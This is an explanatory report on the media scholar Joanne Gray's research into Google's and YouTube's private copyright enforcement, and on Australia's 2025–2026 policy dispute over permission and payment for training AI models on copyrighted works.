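# Joanne Gray on copyright law and generative AI

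## Joanne Gray and what she has said about AI training

Joanne Gray is a lecturer in digital cultures at the University of Sydney who studies the power that companies such as Google and Meta hold over life online. She is also an affiliate of the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), a national research centre funded by the Australian Research Council. Her ADM+S profile, *Dr Joanne Gray*, also lists her as commissioning editor of the journal Policy & Internet. She was previously a lecturer in the School of Communication at Queensland University of Technology in Brisbane and a chief investigator at its Digital Media Research Centre. According to Internet Policy Review's *Joanne E. Gray*, she was a visiting researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016 and completed a postdoctoral fellowship in 2019 with Nicolas Suzor, a specialist in how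 online platforms make and enforce rules. Her book on Google's role in copyright law came out in 2020.

Generative AI systems learn patterns from huge quantities of existing material, much of it under copyright, and use them to produce text, images or music. In Australia, as elsewhere, writers, musicians, publishers and technology companies disagree about whether a company needs permission to train on protected works, whether the law should contain an exception for training, and how creators should be paid. These disputes also raise the question of how much power AI companies have compared with the publishers, record labels and studios that own much of the material. Gray's two main subjects are copyright and corporate power, so her views on all four questions would be useful.

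### How training copies works

Training data is the text, images, music and other material from which a model learns. Developers gather much of it with crawlers, programs that visit web pages and save what they find. In the programme for the University of Sydney's conference *AI, Governance and Trust in Digital Societies* (2023), the AI scholar Kate Crawford put ChatGPT's training set at hundreds of billions of words, and LAION-5B, a collection used for image generators, at almost 6 billion pairs of images and text.

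Copying happens at several points. The crawler or a later download puts a first copy on the developer's servers. Engineers then remove duplicates, filter out unwanted material and convert the rest into a form the model can process, which usually creates more copies. During training, the computer loads these files in batches, has the model predict missing or upcoming pieces, and adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) so that the next prediction is a little better. Companies often keep the dataset afterwards in case they want to clean it again or retrain the model.

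Copyright gives its owner the exclusive right to reproduce a work. Anyone who reproduces all or a substantial part of it without permission infringes that right unless an exception applies. A copy made for training can therefore infringe even if no human reads it and the finished model produces nothing resembling the original. The law firm Mallesons' *Generative AI and copyright law* accordingly treats inputs (what goes into training) separately from outputs (what the system generates). Whether the model's weights are themselves a copy is harder to decide, because they are not an archive of files, but some models can reproduce passages from their training data almost word for word.

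Different people may also make the copies. To work out which actor might be liable at each stage, Wojciechowski and Simone (2025), in *Do You Copy?*, trace the supply chain of text-to-image systems from the creation of training data through machine learning to the development and deployment of the model. This is needed for a dataset like LAION-5B because its makers published captions and links to images, not the image files. Anyone who wants to train on the pictures has to download them, which creates a new set of copies.

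Copyright law is also national, so an Australian claim over training generally requires copying that took place in Australia. Chambers and Partners' *Copyright and AI training in Australia* notes that most training happens offshore. In the United Kingdom, the picture agency Getty Images sued the image-generation company Stability AI but withdrew its claims about training during closing submissions, largely because the training had taken place elsewhere. Even a strict Australian rule might therefore not cover a model trained in the United States and offered to Australian users.

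### Fair dealing, fair use and text and data mining

Australian law allows some copying as fair dealing. A court first asks whether the copying was for a purpose listed in the Copyright Act, such as research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, or reporting the news. If it was, the court then asks whether the copying was fair. Copying for an unlisted purpose does not qualify, however harmless it may be. Training an AI model is not a listed purpose, so a company would have to argue that it falls under one that is, probably research or study.

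That looks difficult for a commercial product. Macquarie University advises people who upload material to AI tools that fair dealing is less likely to apply if the platform trains on the upload, and it recommends private tools that don't. This is cautious advice from one institution, not a ruling, but the structure of the Act supports the same conclusion.

Under fair use, the American rule, a court may excuse copying for any purpose after weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for it. This lets judges deal with technologies that no legislature foresaw, but it makes the result hard to predict. Edward Lee (2025), a law professor at Santa Clara University, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI training was a "novel question of law" and focused on two decisions from that summer. In one, Judge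 William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. In the other, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for Meta on training, because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market, but he wrote that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances.

A text-and-data-mining exception would be a narrower change than adopting fair use. Text and data mining means using computers to find patterns in large bodies of material, and researchers did it long before chatbots, for instance to search thousands of medical papers for links between drugs and side effects. An exception allows the necessary copying without the rights holder's permission. Lawmakers can narrow it by confining it to non-commercial research, requiring that the user had lawful access to the work, or letting rights holders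 opt out. ArtsHub's *An opt‑out system for AI companies to access creative works doesn’t gel* (2026) reports the objection that an opt-out impedes creators' rights by forcing them to act to protect what the Copyright Act already gives them.

In 2025 the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's economic advisory body, consulted on an exception of this kind. According to Startup Daily, it would have created a new category of fair dealing that let local companies train models on Australians' copyright material without permission. Jonathan Harlen (2025), in *AI versus artists*, called the proposal a limited "fair use" exception and warned that creators could see their work absorbed into the next wave of AI systems. Fair dealing is easily confused with fair use, but the difference matters. Under a new fair dealing category, training would satisfy the first of the two questions above,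 but a court could still find a particular company's copying unfair.

Like AI companies, the Australian education sector wants looser copyright rules. According to Macquarie's guidance, it has long asked for American-style fair use or, failing that, a more limited exception for text and data mining. Universities copy material for teaching and research, so a rule written with OpenAI or Google in mind would affect them too.

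### Creators and rights holders

Copyright law deals with owners, who are often not the artists and writers usually mentioned in public debate about AI training. A novelist may assign copyright to a publisher, a band may sign its recordings over to a label, and an employer commonly owns what its staff produce at work. Pearls and Irritations' *Artists need copyright plus in the age of AI* points out that the words "creator" and "creative" do not appear in the roughly 700 printed pages of Australia's Copyright Act, and argues that copyright has served owners and technology companies better than the people who make the work.

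Kimberlee Weatherall, a professor at Sydney Law School, made the same distinction in July 2026 when the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised that creators would keep control of their work. She said in the University of Sydney's *Experts respond to PM's 'AI in Australia's interest' address* (2026) that protecting creators is not necessarily the same as protecting copyright, since many creators have assigned their copyright or never had it.

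If the law requires a licence for training, the rights holder is entitled to grant it and may agree to terms that the creator dislikes. The rights holder also receives the fee. How much of it reaches the creator depends on a contract that the parties may well have signed before anyone had thought about AI training. A rule that makes AI companies pay could therefore help a large publisher a good deal but do very little for its authors.

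### Gray's own statements

Gray distinguished between artists and industry in a similar way well before the present dispute. In *Google Rules*, an extract from her book that she published in February 2020, Gray (2020) writes that she had worked closely with artists for most of her career and that copyright is important for anyone building a career from creative practice. But she had long felt that something was wrong with the policy debate, which in her view gives too much attention to established industry players and relies on ideas far removed from how artists work and what they need. The extract, which appeared more than two years before ChatGPT, mentions artificial intelligence once, in a list of the ingredients of Google's copyright story, and does not discuss training.

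Her clearest statement about AI is in her biographical note at Internet Policy Review, which she wrote after the book, while still in Queensland. In it, she says her research agenda follows from her view that keeping social and political systems democratic requires confronting the multinational corporations that dominate the digital environment and, increasingly, the way they develop and deploy AI. Her later profile at The Conversation, a news site that publishes articles by academics, describes the same interest in how platforms "exercise private power" and in possible policy responses.

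This is the closest Gray comes to addressing any of the four questions, and it covers only half of the one about power. She names technology companies as a threat but does not compare them with rights holders, some of which are also large multinationals. No statement by her has been found on whether training needs permission, whether Australia should have an exception or how creators should be paid. She may have discussed these questions in an editorial for Policy & Internet or in a comment to a journalist.

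On 27 September 2023, Gray's department at the University of Sydney held a day of talks on AI, governance and trust, with themes that included the creative industries and the legal risks of generative AI. The University of Sydney's *Event* lists a half-hour conversation between Gray and Professor Johanna Weaver, titled "Policy and Governance Challenges of AI". The programme does not record what they said, and the title is too broad to show whether they discussed copyright.

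Several people around Gray have written about AI and copyright, but their statements do not establish her views. Weatherall, Angus and colleagues (2024), in *ADM+S Submission to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence*, told the Australian Senate that existing laws have little capacity to deal with the use of copyright material to generate value that is then unfairly distributed. Gray is not among the 16 researchers who put their names to it, and they cautioned that even a contributing author might not agree with every comment in it. In August 2025 Weatherall argued on national radio that current copyright frameworks leave both creators and AI developers in legal limbo, which ADM+S's *Expert calls for baseline AI regulation to protect creators* (2025) reports as her view and not the centre's. Weatherall and Terry Flew wrote *Submission to the UK Copyright and AI Consultation*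 for a different Sydney body, the Centre for AI, Trust and Governance, and not on behalf of Gray or ADM+S.

Gray's colleagues at the University of Sydney do not share a single view that could be attributed to her. The university collected reactions to the Albanese speech from 11 academics, not including Gray. The author Anna Funder accused AI companies of the biggest act of copyright theft in history. Eduardo Velloso, a computer scientist, thought protecting artists' copyright was important but technically very difficult to enforce. Weatherall called the question deeply complex and the debate very polarised, and added that people often forget the use of data for research.

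## Gray's research on Google, YouTube and copyright

When Gray began looking into Google's relationship with copyright, she wondered whether the company might be a corporate "white knight", a technology giant that wanted copyright law to allow more public access to works and more creative freedom. Hollywood and Rupert Murdoch thought it was a parasite that would destroy any chance of commercial success in the creative industries. Gray soon decided that both descriptions were inaccurate, and she explains why in *Google Rules*.

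### The argument of Google Rules

The book starts with the policy debate, in which film studios, record labels and publishers press for more rights and stronger enforcement. Google presses for limits on copyright, especially fair use and safe harbour rules, which protect platforms from liability for what their users upload. Gray argues that the public interest suffers because powerful industries dominate this debate. On that view, Google became a strong opponent of the older industries but did not represent the public.

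Gray then traces how Google acquired its influence. In her 2018 thesis, which has almost the same title as the book, she divides the routes into political, legal and private ones. The political route includes lobbying, on which companies spent millions of dollars. The legal route is litigation to defend an approach she calls "innovate first, permission later", in which Google launches a service that uses other people's work and argues afterwards that it needed no licence. The private route is agreements with media companies, whose terms Google enforces with its own technology. Gray's chapters follow a similar order, from Google's policy agenda to the lawsuits, the fights over Google News in Europe, private rule-making and finally monopoly.

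Gray's criticism of Google centres on its use of private agreements to set copyright rules. Parliaments debate copyright statutes in public and courts publish their reasons when they apply them, but Google and a record label can settle their rules in a confidential contract. Software then applies those rules to millions of uploads, and a user who loses a video can inspect neither the contract nor the software. *Governed by Google* (Gray, 2017), a set of slides for a roundtable in Texas, gave an example from YouTube's help pages. YouTube warned that its agreements with some music companies might require it to handle videos containing their music differently, and that the normal appeal process would sometimes be unavailable. A private contract could therefore remove a protection that YouTube's published rules appeared to offer everyone.

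Google's interests partly overlap with the public's, because Google earns more when people can find and watch more material, and people generally want to do so. In her slides, Gray credits even Content ID with bringing in revenue for rights holders, making more content available and reducing the legal risk to YouTube's users. The interests diverge when private bargaining decides what users may do and users cannot hold the bargaining parties to account.

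A defender of Google could answer that no platform of YouTube's size could operate without private rules. Users upload more than 500 hours of video every minute, and no court could examine more than a sliver of it. Gray's 2017 proposals accept automated enforcement and attach four conditions to it:

- Enforcement systems should take account of copyright exceptions.
- Platforms should publish the copyright rules they apply, including those they negotiate privately.
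- People whose material a platform removes should receive a notice explaining their legal options, with a right of reply that no contract or algorithm can bypass.
- Platforms should record every enforcement action and publish the data.

Publishing data mostly requires the platforms to be willing. Accounting for copyright exceptions is much harder, because software can identify the film a clip comes from but has difficulty determining whether the uploader is criticising it. Gray called these guidelines preliminary and addressed them to the platforms, so without legislation they would depend on Google's cooperation. By the time of the book, she treated the regulation of Google itself as one of the most pressing policy questions of the time and offered several strategies for it.

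### The scanning of library books

Google tested "innovate first, permission later" on a very large scale with its book-scanning project. In December 2004 it announced agreements with major libraries to scan their collections. It copied whole books, many still in copyright, without first asking the rights holders, and made the text searchable. For books in copyright, users saw only a few lines around the phrase they searched for, which Google called snippets. Cybersalon puts the number of scanned books at 20 million.

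The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, brought a class action against Google in September 2005. openDemocracy doubted that the biographer, children's author and poet who fronted the case could represent every affected writer. It also thought Google had a strong fair use defence, because an index was no substitute for buying the book. The Association of American Publishers sued that year too. In *The Google Book Search Settlement*, Pappalardo says both groups complained of "massive copyright infringement".

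The parties agreed to settle in October 2008, on terms that went far beyond search. Google would have gained the right to sell access to entire out-of-print books and share the income, unless the rights holder opted out. Judge Denny Chin rejected the deal in March 2011, as Quadrant reported. He objected that it would have given Google rights over books whose owners had not consented, and an advantage over competitors that had not copied books first.

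On the remaining question of fair use, Chin ruled for Google in 2013, and a federal appeals court upheld his decision in 2015 in an opinion by Judge Pierre Leval. Leval reasoned that copying a whole book to make it searchable served a different purpose from the book itself, and that the snippets showed too little to replace it. *Fair use is not your enemy*, a report of his later appearance at the London Book Fair, describes the public as copyright's "primary intended beneficiary", while authors keep their legitimate commercial interest in distribution. Rimmer (2017), in *The Foxfire of Fair Use*, called Google's victory after a decade of litigation an important milestone for copyright law.

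The court had to decide whether Google could make the copies, not who should control a collection that Google had built from publicly funded libraries. Cybersalon's writer asked Leval whether the law might one day develop something like "fair ownership" for such cases, and he replied that this would undermine all of copyright.

Gray's argument is more about control than copying. Readers gained the ability to search millions of books, and Google gained a collection that few competitors could afford to reproduce, although the libraries kept copies of their own scans. Her chapter title "From Access to Monopoly" suggests that she would consider both results important. This is an inference from the outline of her argument, and it does not show whether she thinks the court was right.

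### How Content ID handles an upload

Google bought YouTube in 2006 and introduced Content ID the following year, when the media company Viacom was suing YouTube for $1 billion. American law already required YouTube to remove infringing videos when a rights holder sent it a notice. Content ID goes further by looking for such videos even without a notice.

A rights holder gives YouTube a reference copy of a song, film or programme and chooses whether to block matching videos, collect their advertising income, or leave them alone and receive their viewing figures. YouTube's Content ID system reduces the reference copy to a digital fingerprint, compares users' uploads with it, and automatically applies the rights holder's choice to any match. Kaye and Gray (2021), in *Copyright Gossip*, cite Google's own estimate that Content ID managed over 98% of copyright matters on YouTube.

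An uploader who thinks a claim is wrong can dispute it, but the dispute goes to the claimant. Under the rules that Kaye and Gray describe, the claimant had 30 days to release the claim, uphold it or request a takedown. If the claimant upheld it, the uploader could appeal, and the claimant decided again. A takedown request automatically put a strike on the uploader's account, and after three strikes the uploader could lose the whole channel. The uploader could file a counter-notification with YouTube only after the appeal, and the claimant then had to show it had started court action to keep the video down. Claimants still answer appeals, but YouTube has since cut the time they have to do so to seven days.

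Few people can make claims through Content ID. According to YouTube's transparency report for the second half of 2021, just over 9,000 partners had access, and applicants needed expert staff and heavily reposted material. Everyone else can report videos through a web form. YouTube also offers a Copyright Match Tool, which searches for reposted videos and lets the user decide what to do about each one. In its *Transparency Report*, Google says that over 3 million channels had that tool by December 2023 and defends the arrangement as a way of matching tools to each rights holder's needs and resources. A small musician can get into the Content ID database through a digital distributor, which then acts as an intermediary between the musician and YouTube.

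### What YouTube removes

YouTube published only broad totals, so outsiders knew little about how often Content ID blocked videos. In *Playing with machines*, Gray and Suzor (2020) tried to measure this from outside the company.

*Algorithmic copyright enforcement on YouTube*, an earlier conference paper (Gray and Suzor, 2019), explains the sampling. Every ten seconds, Gray and Suzor requested 50 videos that users had published about a minute before. Two weeks after publication, their software checked whether each video was still available and, if it was not, recorded YouTube's explanation. In a sample of 59 million videos, 508,406 were unavailable because of a copyright claim. About 80,000 of those were blocked only in the country where the researchers' server was. The paper gives the overall rate as 1.2%, although 508,406 is 0.9% of 59 million.

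To find out what kinds of video disappeared, they labelled about 5,000 by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest by title and description. The classifier, built on Google's language model BERT, was over 93% accurate on test data. For the journal article, Gray and Suzor (2020) enlarged the sample to 76.7 million videos and used the classifier to identify about 13 million in four contested categories: full movies, gameplay, sports and "hacks" (tutorials on getting around copy protection).

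Users had removed the most videos, followed by account terminations, Content ID blocks and, least often, formal takedown notices. Removal rates were very high for videos associated with film piracy and for sports, including both highlights and live streams. Hack videos were also often removed, but mostly because YouTube enforced its own terms of service. Gameplay videos usually stayed up. Game publishers seemed largely to leave them alone, and when one was removed, the claim usually came from a music rights holder.

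The gameplay result matters most for Gray's argument about private power. Streaming a game may well infringe copyright, but it also advertises the game, so publishers have reason to tolerate it. The technology would let them stop tolerating it at any time. Gray and Suzor concluded that a heavily automated system still contained a lot of human discretion, which they welcomed in principle, and that it matters who exercises that discretion and why.

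The study counts removals and YouTube's stated reasons for them. It cannot show whether any removal was legally justified, since that would require someone to watch the video and consider fair use. It may also miss videos that Content ID blocks at upload, because those might never appear in a search for newly published material.

YouTube's labels are another weak point. In *Copyright Moderation on YouTube following the implementation of Article 17 CDSMD*, Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2024) studied 83,676 videos from Germany and France and concluded that the labels greatly understate copyright's role in removals. They argued that many removals attributed to "unknown reasons" or a deleted account are really about copyright, and they counted such videos if they belonged to categories like film, music or sport. Their estimate for copyright removals was 2.17%, compared with about 1% in Gray and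 Suzor's study. They suggest that growing regulatory pressure may explain the difference. But their broader definition would raise the figure even if YouTube's behaviour had not changed, so the two numbers are not good evidence of a trend.

A larger gap is that a study of removals doesn't cover creators whose videos stay online while someone else takes the income from them. YouTube says rights holders choose to collect advertising income on more than 90% of Content ID claims, which leaves the video online. In *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online*, Grosse Ruse-Khan points out that most of the debate has concerned blocking and argues for more attention to monetisation.

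### How YouTube creators talk about copyright

*Copyright Gossip* examines the same system from the creators' side. Kaye, a digital media researcher, and Gray searched YouTube in November and December 2019 for terms such as "copyright strike" and "copyright claim". They collected 213 videos and analysed 144, all in English and posted between 2017 and 2019. The channels ranged from fewer than 1,000 subscribers to more than 5 million. Two researchers separately coded the first 20 videos to check their agreement, which was satisfactory, and one of them coded the other 124.

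Kaye and Gray use "gossip" to mean the opinions, theories and advice that creators exchange about a system whose workings they cannot see. Of the 83 videos that expressed a feeling about YouTube's copyright enforcement, 75 were negative. Opinion on copyright law in general was almost evenly split, with 15 positive videos and 14 negative, so these creators were not simply hostile to copyright.

The most common specific complaint, in 57 videos, was that YouTube permits false claims. In 29, creators said the system favours corporations, and in 24 they saw no point in disputing a claim. The music producer TheFatRat said that another channel had claimed his original song and that he could not find or contact the claimant. A small channel demanded a $50 gift card from another creator to release its claim. A third creator said that Universal Music Group had claimed a video in which he only spoke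 the title "Bohemian Rhapsody".

Many of the videos offered advice. Some creators recommended asking independent musicians for permission, but one who had permission still received a claim because the song contained a sample from another recording. Eight videos suggested distorting sound or pictures to evade the software, and six advised giving up on advertising income from YouTube. Others recommended cutting out the disputed passage whether or not the claim had merit. Kaye and Gray conclude that the threat of claims narrows what people make, even where the law would allow them to use the material.

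The sample cannot show how common any of this is, because the search terms favoured people with a grievance. Someone who has had no trouble with copyright is unlikely to post a video called "copyright strike". The researchers did not investigate whether the claims were false or how accurate the creators' legal knowledge was. Their evidence is much better on how creators understand the system and respond to it. Interviews with social media creators provide some support for this evidence. In *We learn through mistakes*, Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023) found that most of the creators they interviewed censored themselves or avoided certain material for fear of copyright penalties.

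*Risk and abuse* (2021) is a short article for a general audience, also based on 144 YouTube videos. It evidently reports the same research, so it should not count as a second study that confirms the first.

### Creators between YouTube and large rights holders

Kaye and Gray say that YouTube's system is "structurally biased toward large corporate stakeholders". The best evidence for this is YouTube's own rules, which let the claimant judge the first two rounds of a dispute and reserve the strongest tool for a few thousand partners. The evidence that large companies often abuse their position is weaker, because much of it comes from the people they make claims against.

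According to YouTube, uploaders disputed only 0.51% of roughly 2.5 billion copyright claims in 2025, which Google could reasonably cite as a sign that most claims are sound. But uploaders won 67% of those disputes, typically because the claimant gave way or failed to respond in time, so about 8.5 million claims failed when someone objected. If many creators also think that disputing is pointless or too dangerous, as the videos Kaye and Gray studied suggest, then the dispute figures leave out an unknown number of bad claims.

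Testing the system directly avoids some of these problems. In *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand videos in private mode and compared how Content ID responded to different types of copyrighted work. They found the technology advanced and looked to the institutional arrangements around it to explain what goes wrong. This fits Gray's emphasis on who sets the rules and who can use the tools.

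The American digital-rights group EFF says creators no longer need Hollywood but now depend on a few platforms, and for video mostly on one. Gray adds that the platform and the large rights holders can also settle terms between themselves. A musician may still earn well from Content ID if a distributor registers the songs and passes on the money, but can also lose income to a mistaken claim, with little prospect of help from YouTube.

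Stronger legal duties on platforms may not improve this. Kaye and Gray warned that European proposals for faster removal could increase abusive claims unless lawmakers also required transparency and a fair process. Dergacheva and Katzenbach later found that copyright accounted for 64% of removals in Germany, which had implemented new EU copyright rules early, and 40% in France. They consider the new rules the more plausible explanation for the gap, though other differences between the two countries could also have contributed.

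Creators have occasionally won concessions directly from YouTube. In 2019, after years of complaints, YouTube began telling them which part of a video a claim referred to. The video-maker John Green, whose comments are in Kaye and Gray's sample, argued that YouTube "matters far more than the courts for copyright law". This was true in practice for most people in the study, since a change in YouTube's policy could affect their income overnight and few of them would ever take a copyright claim to court.

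## Permission and payment for AI training in Australia

Like Gray's YouTube research, Australia's dispute over AI training involves technology companies, large rights holders, and creators who depend on both. In this dispute, though, Parliament will write the rules, and much of the argument since 2025 has been about what the government wants them to be.

### Policy since August 2025

The Productivity Commission raised the idea of a copyright exception in an interim report on data and digital technology. The consultation ran from 5 August to 15 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. *Copyright and AI* (Milicevic and Giles, 2025) lists the Commission's three options: leave the law alone, make licensing easier, or add a fair dealing exception for text and data mining. Commissioner Stephen King later told a Senate committee that copyright was only a case study, meant to show why the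 government should check existing laws for gaps. The Australian Law Reform Commission had recommended fair use in 2013, partly to allow text and data mining, but Parliament never adopted it.

Attorney-General Michelle Rowland rejected the exception on 26 October 2025. It would have let AI developers use Australian works "for free and without permission", according to the Attorney-General's Department. Rowland asked the government's Copyright and AI Reference Group, which includes technology companies and creative organisations, to consider whether Australia needed a new paid collective licence or should keep relying on voluntary deals. The group met two days later, and the department then sought written feedback. In April 2026, the government repeated that it was not considering an exception, in a response quoted in the Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry*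 (2026).

By July, AI companies including Anthropic were still pressing for a copyright carve-out, offering billions of dollars in data centres in return, and the governing Labor Party was split, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Australia AI copyright fight*. The companies had also proposed a fund for creatives, which met resistance, as So (2026) reported in *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse*.

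In his 15 July speech, *AI in Australia's interests*, Prime Minister Albanese said that no company should train AI on Australian books, music, art or news without the artist's control, including control of the price: "Anything less, is theft." But he also said that his government was serious about attracting frontier AI investment. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*, the new office's job is to "unlock AI training in Australia" with strong copyright protections.

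Two months later, on 15 September, the independent senator David Pocock tabled confidential consultation slides titled "AI on Australian Terms". Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes two models, both of which would require creators to "digitally protect" their work to keep it out of training. Under an extended collective licence, AI companies would pay collecting societies, which license works for many rights holders and share out the fees. The licence would also cover people who had never joined a society. Under a quota, an AI company that had signed enough deals with rights holders could train on all other unprotected Australian material without paying more. The slides don't specify the quota's size or duration, according to EconoTimes' *Some Grayndler Artists Question Australia's AI Copyright Options* (2026).

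Accounts of Australian policy contradict one another because some treat promises or proposals as decisions. Twelve days after the speech, Morrow (2026) wrote in *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay* that the government had "legislated" to protect creatives, but Albanese had only said that it would. In October the Authors Guild (2026) told American writers in *Australia May Legalize AI Training on Your Books* that Australia had announced plans to allow training without a licence. Yet on 29 September Rowland had said that the government preferred voluntary licensing, was considering a broad range of approaches and was not pursuing a broad text-and-data-mining exception. Public submissions closed on 9 October. On 2 November the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of creative-industry groups, wrote to Albanese that the government still had not released any legislative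 text.

Albanese is aiming to bring the wider AI standards to Parliament early in 2027. In December 2026, then, the existing Copyright Act still applies, and a company that copies protected works in Australia for training needs permission or an existing exception. The models under discussion would change this to very different degrees:

| Arrangement | Can a rights holder refuse? | Who sets the price? |
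|---|---|---|
| Voluntary licence | Yes, the company must ask first | The two parties |
| Collective licence for members | Yes, by staying out of the scheme | The society and the company, with the Copyright Tribunal available if they disagree |
| Extended collective licence with opt-out | Yes, but only by taking action | The scheme, including for non-members who do nothing |
| Quota | Yes, but only by taking action | The parties to the quota deals; other rights holders receive nothing |
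| Statutory licence | No | The parties or, failing agreement, the Copyright Tribunal |

A voluntary licence meets the standard Albanese set in July if the artist owns the copyright. A quota clearly does not meet it, because an artist outside the deals who does nothing gives up both control and payment.

### The arguments for each position

Technology companies mostly make an economic case for a copyright exception. Scott Farquhar, who chairs the Tech Council of Australia, argued in 2025 that changing copyright law could bring in billions of dollars of foreign investment. In September 2026, OpenAI's Ann O'Leary reportedly said that her company "isn't ready" to discuss training in Australia while talks are stuck on "the gating problem of the copyright barriers".

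A better argument for an exception doesn't depend on anyone's investment plans. The Law Reform Commission noted a growing view that text and data mining should not infringe copyright because it is a "non-expressive" use, in which the computer looks for patterns and nobody reads the copy for its own sake. An exception would also save researchers and small companies from tracing millions of owners. This argument is persuasive for a search through medical papers, but weaker for a system whose output may compete with the novels and songs it was trained on.

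Collecting societies and authors reply that AI companies can already buy what they need. Dean Ormston, who runs the music-licensing body APRA AMCOS, said, "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price." The Australian Society of Authors (2025) wants any use of Australian copyright material for training to be "subject to licensing arrangements". ARIA (2026), which represents the recording industry, argues that a commercial market depends on control of price, value and terms of use. The Copyright Agency (2025), which collects fees for text and images, knows of "no market failure" that would justify government intervention.

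Some of that market exists. The Copyright Agency (2026) points to a British generative AI licence that publishers can choose to join and an American licence for AI training, and is working on its own collective licences. But publishers and collecting societies can license only what they control. Crawlers also collect blogs, forum posts and photographs by people who belong to no collecting society, and voluntary licensing offers no practical way to get permission for all of this work.

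The best reason for combining an opt-out with an extended collective licence is that the user gets one permission covering nearly everything, and money could reach creators who would never have negotiated a deal. The consultation slides list "compensation", "control" and certainty for all stakeholders among their principles. ArtsHub quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles as calling the economic opportunity of working with frontier companies "enormous".

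Opponents say the government is reviving what it rejected. Shadow attorney-general Michaelia Cash called the leaked plan "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on". The trade body News/Media Alliance (2026) and other rights holders told Albanese that opt-outs don't work in the EU and rely on "burdensome registries or unworkable technical means". One such means is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers what not to collect. An illustrator cannot edit that file on a client's website, and the file doesn't cover copies that other people have posted elsewhere. The objection is hard to answer unless an opt-out can attach to the work itself, wherever a crawler finds it.

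Others doubt that copyright is the right tool. Carys Craig, a law professor at York University in Toronto, warns of a "copyright trap", the belief that stronger copyright is the best way to support human creators. She argues that it is more likely to satisfy a few powerful owners and hurt the vulnerable people drawn to it. She also rejects the assumptions that anything valuable must be somebody's property and that unauthorised copying is always wrong. In Australia, UNSW's *Copyright Plus proposes a fairer deal for creators* (2026) presents a framework meant to help creators "without turning back the clock on AI". The Association of Artist Managers is less critical of copyright, but its *PM Doubles-Down on Copyright Protection* (2026) calls copyright "just the starting point".

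Tools other than copyright can also protect creators. The Writers Guild of America won limits on Hollywood studios' use of AI in its 2023 contract, without any change to copyright law. Morrow gives another reason to look beyond copyright: much First Nations knowledge belongs to communities, is not fixed in a single work and has no individual author, so even a strict licensing rule might leave it unprotected. These alternatives are politically harder, because copyright already gives owners a claim they can take to court, whereas Parliament would first have to pass a levy, a new labour right or a cultural-protection law. Creators who gave up their copyright claims in the hope of such a law could be left without either form of protection.

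### Training done abroad

All four positions face the problem that most training happens outside Australia, where Australian copyright law generally does not apply. Albanese's statement that "no company" should train on Australian work without the artist's control therefore goes much further than the Copyright Act can enforce on its own. The Copyright Agency implicitly accepted this in its 2025 submission, which said it would raise the issue of compensation for overseas training separately.

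It also explains why data centres are central to the dispute. Anthropic has signed a deal to lease part of a proposed data-centre hub in Queensland, but Information Age expects the company only to run its Claude models there, not train them, unless the law changes. Running a finished model does not require copying the training data again. A strict rule may therefore keep training out of Australia without stopping the use of Australian works, while a looser rule may attract training but bring creators little money. AI companies have leverage because they can threaten to stay away, but the government has some too. Albanese pointed out that AI needs land and energy, so Australia can "set the terms".

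One possible term is a condition on selling the model. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, according to its recitals, this applies wherever training took place. It is uncertain how far the EU can enforce that against copying in California. But a condition on sale covers the product sold to local customers, which an ordinary infringement claim in Australia may not. Past training is harder to address. In the University of Sydney's collection of reactions, the author Anna Funder took Albanese to have left open the possibility of a reparations fund, but his published speech does not mention one.

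Gray does not address offshore training in her statements. Her account of Google's "innovate first, permission later" approach suggests that she would be wary of letting companies use copying they have already done as an argument for changing the law. Her work on YouTube also suggests that a service's rules for access can matter more to creators than the rules a national court would apply.

### Who receives the money

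The settlement in Bartz v. Anthropic is a useful example because its figures are public. Three authors sued Anthropic in the United States on behalf of a much larger group, and in 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion. The final list contained about 482,000 books, or roughly $3,100 per book before lawyers' fees and costs. If fees and costs took 20%, for example, about $2,490 per book would remain. For trade and university-press books in which author and publisher both have a claim, the default is an even split, which would give the author about $1,240. A contract can change that split, and a self-published author who kept all the rights can receive the whole amount.

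This settlement was over pirated copies and did not set a price for training. Judge Alsup had already ruled that training on the books was fair use. Anthropic was still at risk over the shadow libraries it had downloaded, since American courts can award from $750 to $150,000 per work where infringement was wilful. Australia has no such fixed scale of damages, so an Australian author would have far less bargaining power in a similar case. The settlement also covered only books whose owners had registered them with the US Copyright Office within certain time limits, so an Australian author whose book was in Anthropic's pirated library could receive nothing.

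The example shows that money can reach authors if the scheme specifies their share. An ordinary licence may not do so, in which case the publishing contract determines what the author receives. AAM says the artist or songwriter very often does not hold the copyright in music. ARIA's statement that "the artist decides what their work is worth" is therefore untrue of many recordings, where the label decides.

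A collective licence could set the creator's share in its distribution rules, but none of the five arrangements in the table does so automatically. Under a statutory licence, users usually pay a declared collecting society, according to Milicevic and Giles. The society's rules and its members' contracts would therefore determine how the money is divided. The industry groups could greatly strengthen their case by committing to a minimum share for creators and publishing the payments. A right to payment that creators cannot sign away would be stronger than such a commitment.

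In *Google Rules*, Gray criticised the copyright debate for giving established industry too much attention and artists' needs too little. She was not discussing AI, but it is reasonable to infer that she would ask who receives a licence fee before welcoming it. Content ID has produced income for rights holders, but it gives its strongest tools to large companies and lets claimants judge the first rounds of a dispute. Someone could cite her findings in support of a collective licence with open accounts and independent appeals, or against handing more power to the same intermediaries.

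### Licence costs and competition

Paid licences could help the richest AI firms by keeping smaller ones out. Anthropic had just raised $13 billion from investors when it agreed to its $1.5 billion settlement, which would have bankrupted almost any start-up. Negotiating with hundreds of publishers is also a largely fixed cost, so it is hardest to bear for a company with few customers. The quota model could make this worse if every developer must sign the same number of deals before it may use everything else, because OpenAI can afford deals that an Australian newcomer probably can't.

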